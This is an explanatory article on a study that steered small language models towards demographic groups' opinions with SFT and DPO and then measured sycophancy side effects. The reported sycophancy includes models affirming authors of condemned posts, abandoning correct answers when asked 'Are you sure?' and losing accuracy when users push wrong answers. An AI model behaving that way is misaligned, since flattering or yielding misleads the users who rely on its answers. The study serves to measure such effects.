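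The researchers took their training data from surveys by the Pew Research Center in the United States. A language model rewrote each survey question as a message to a chatbot and wrote replies, each defending one answer option. In each preference pair, the chosen reply defended the group's most common answer and the rejected reply defended another option. The researchers built these pairs for 13 groups defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status.

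They steered four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, towards each group by persona prompting, SFT and DPO, which gave 156 steered versions. Groups defined by the same attribute had the same training questions and number of pairs, with 28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans and 13,500 each for men and women. They then measured how often a model's preferred answer matched the group's most common answer on 265 new questions.

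DPO produced the largest gains, but they were unequal. The table shows averages over the four models for the three attributes on which the researchers found a clear difference.

| Group | Before training | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
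| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

The advantage of Democrats over Republicans had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 11.4 points. For never-married people over married or partnered ones, the interval was 0.1 to 6.7 points, which barely excludes zero. These intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each version only once. An average over all 13 groups would have hidden the unequal gains. These aren't necessarily unfair, since some groups may agree less among themselves or start further from the model's existing opinions.

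Zhao and colleagues also checked that the models had learned each group's views and not just popular ones. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, the original models picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After DPO, models trained for that group picked it 40.6% of the time, and models trained for another group picked it 28.0%. Any developer with preference pairs from two or more groups can run this check.

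The sycophancy tests did not mention a group, and the models trained with SFT or DPO received no persona. In some tests, which used factual questions, the user suggested a wrong answer, doubted the right one, or asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. Others used Reddit posts by people whose behaviour the community had condemned. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated how warmly each reply affirmed the poster, how fully it accepted the poster's account and how much it hedged. The researchers filtered out posts that revealed the poster's background. When people checked 120 of the remaining posts, they could infer politics from only one, but gender from 22 and marital status from 22, with possible overlap.

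The effect of DPO differed by group more than chance would explain on three of the seven measures: affirmation of the author and two measures of giving way when challenged. Models trained for Democrats affirmed authors more than those trained for Republicans, averaging 2.93 against 2.66 on a five-point scale. But they were less likely to abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", doing so on 10% of questions compared with 13%. When the judge scored the same 600 replies five times, individual scores varied, but the difference in affirmation was in the same direction every time.

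The measures moved in different directions, so combining them into one sycophancy score hid much of the change. Nine of the 52 models trained with DPO had a combined score close to the original model's, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

SFT had larger side effects than DPO, even though it improved opinion matching less. It reduced hedging in all 52 models trained with it, by more than one point on the five-point scale. This may be because the chosen replies were written to take a side, and SFT trains a model to reproduce them. When users pushed towards a wrong answer, models trained with SFT lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, and those trained with DPO lost 5.1.

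Zhao and colleagues hesitate to call all of this sycophancy. In one post, a father said he had stopped his 14-year-old daughter from joining an astronomy club. A model trained for Democrats called him "a concerned and involved parent" but questioned his decision. The version trained for Republicans supported him, but less warmly. The most similar training question was whether there is enough emphasis on encouraging girls, and the two groups had answered it differently. The models may therefore have applied what they had learned about a group's values to a new case, rather than becoming more or less sycophantic. The similarity between the post and the question doesn't prove that the question caused the replies.

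The study also had no model trained on everyone's pooled answers, so it can't show whether group-specific pairs cause more sycophancy than standard ones. A developer who has trained both models for the main comparison can find out by running the same tests on each. Zhao and colleagues also suggest dividing respondents at random into artificial groups and training on those as a control. If models for the artificial groups differ as much as models for Democrats and Republicans do, the side effects come from training on any narrow set of opinions.
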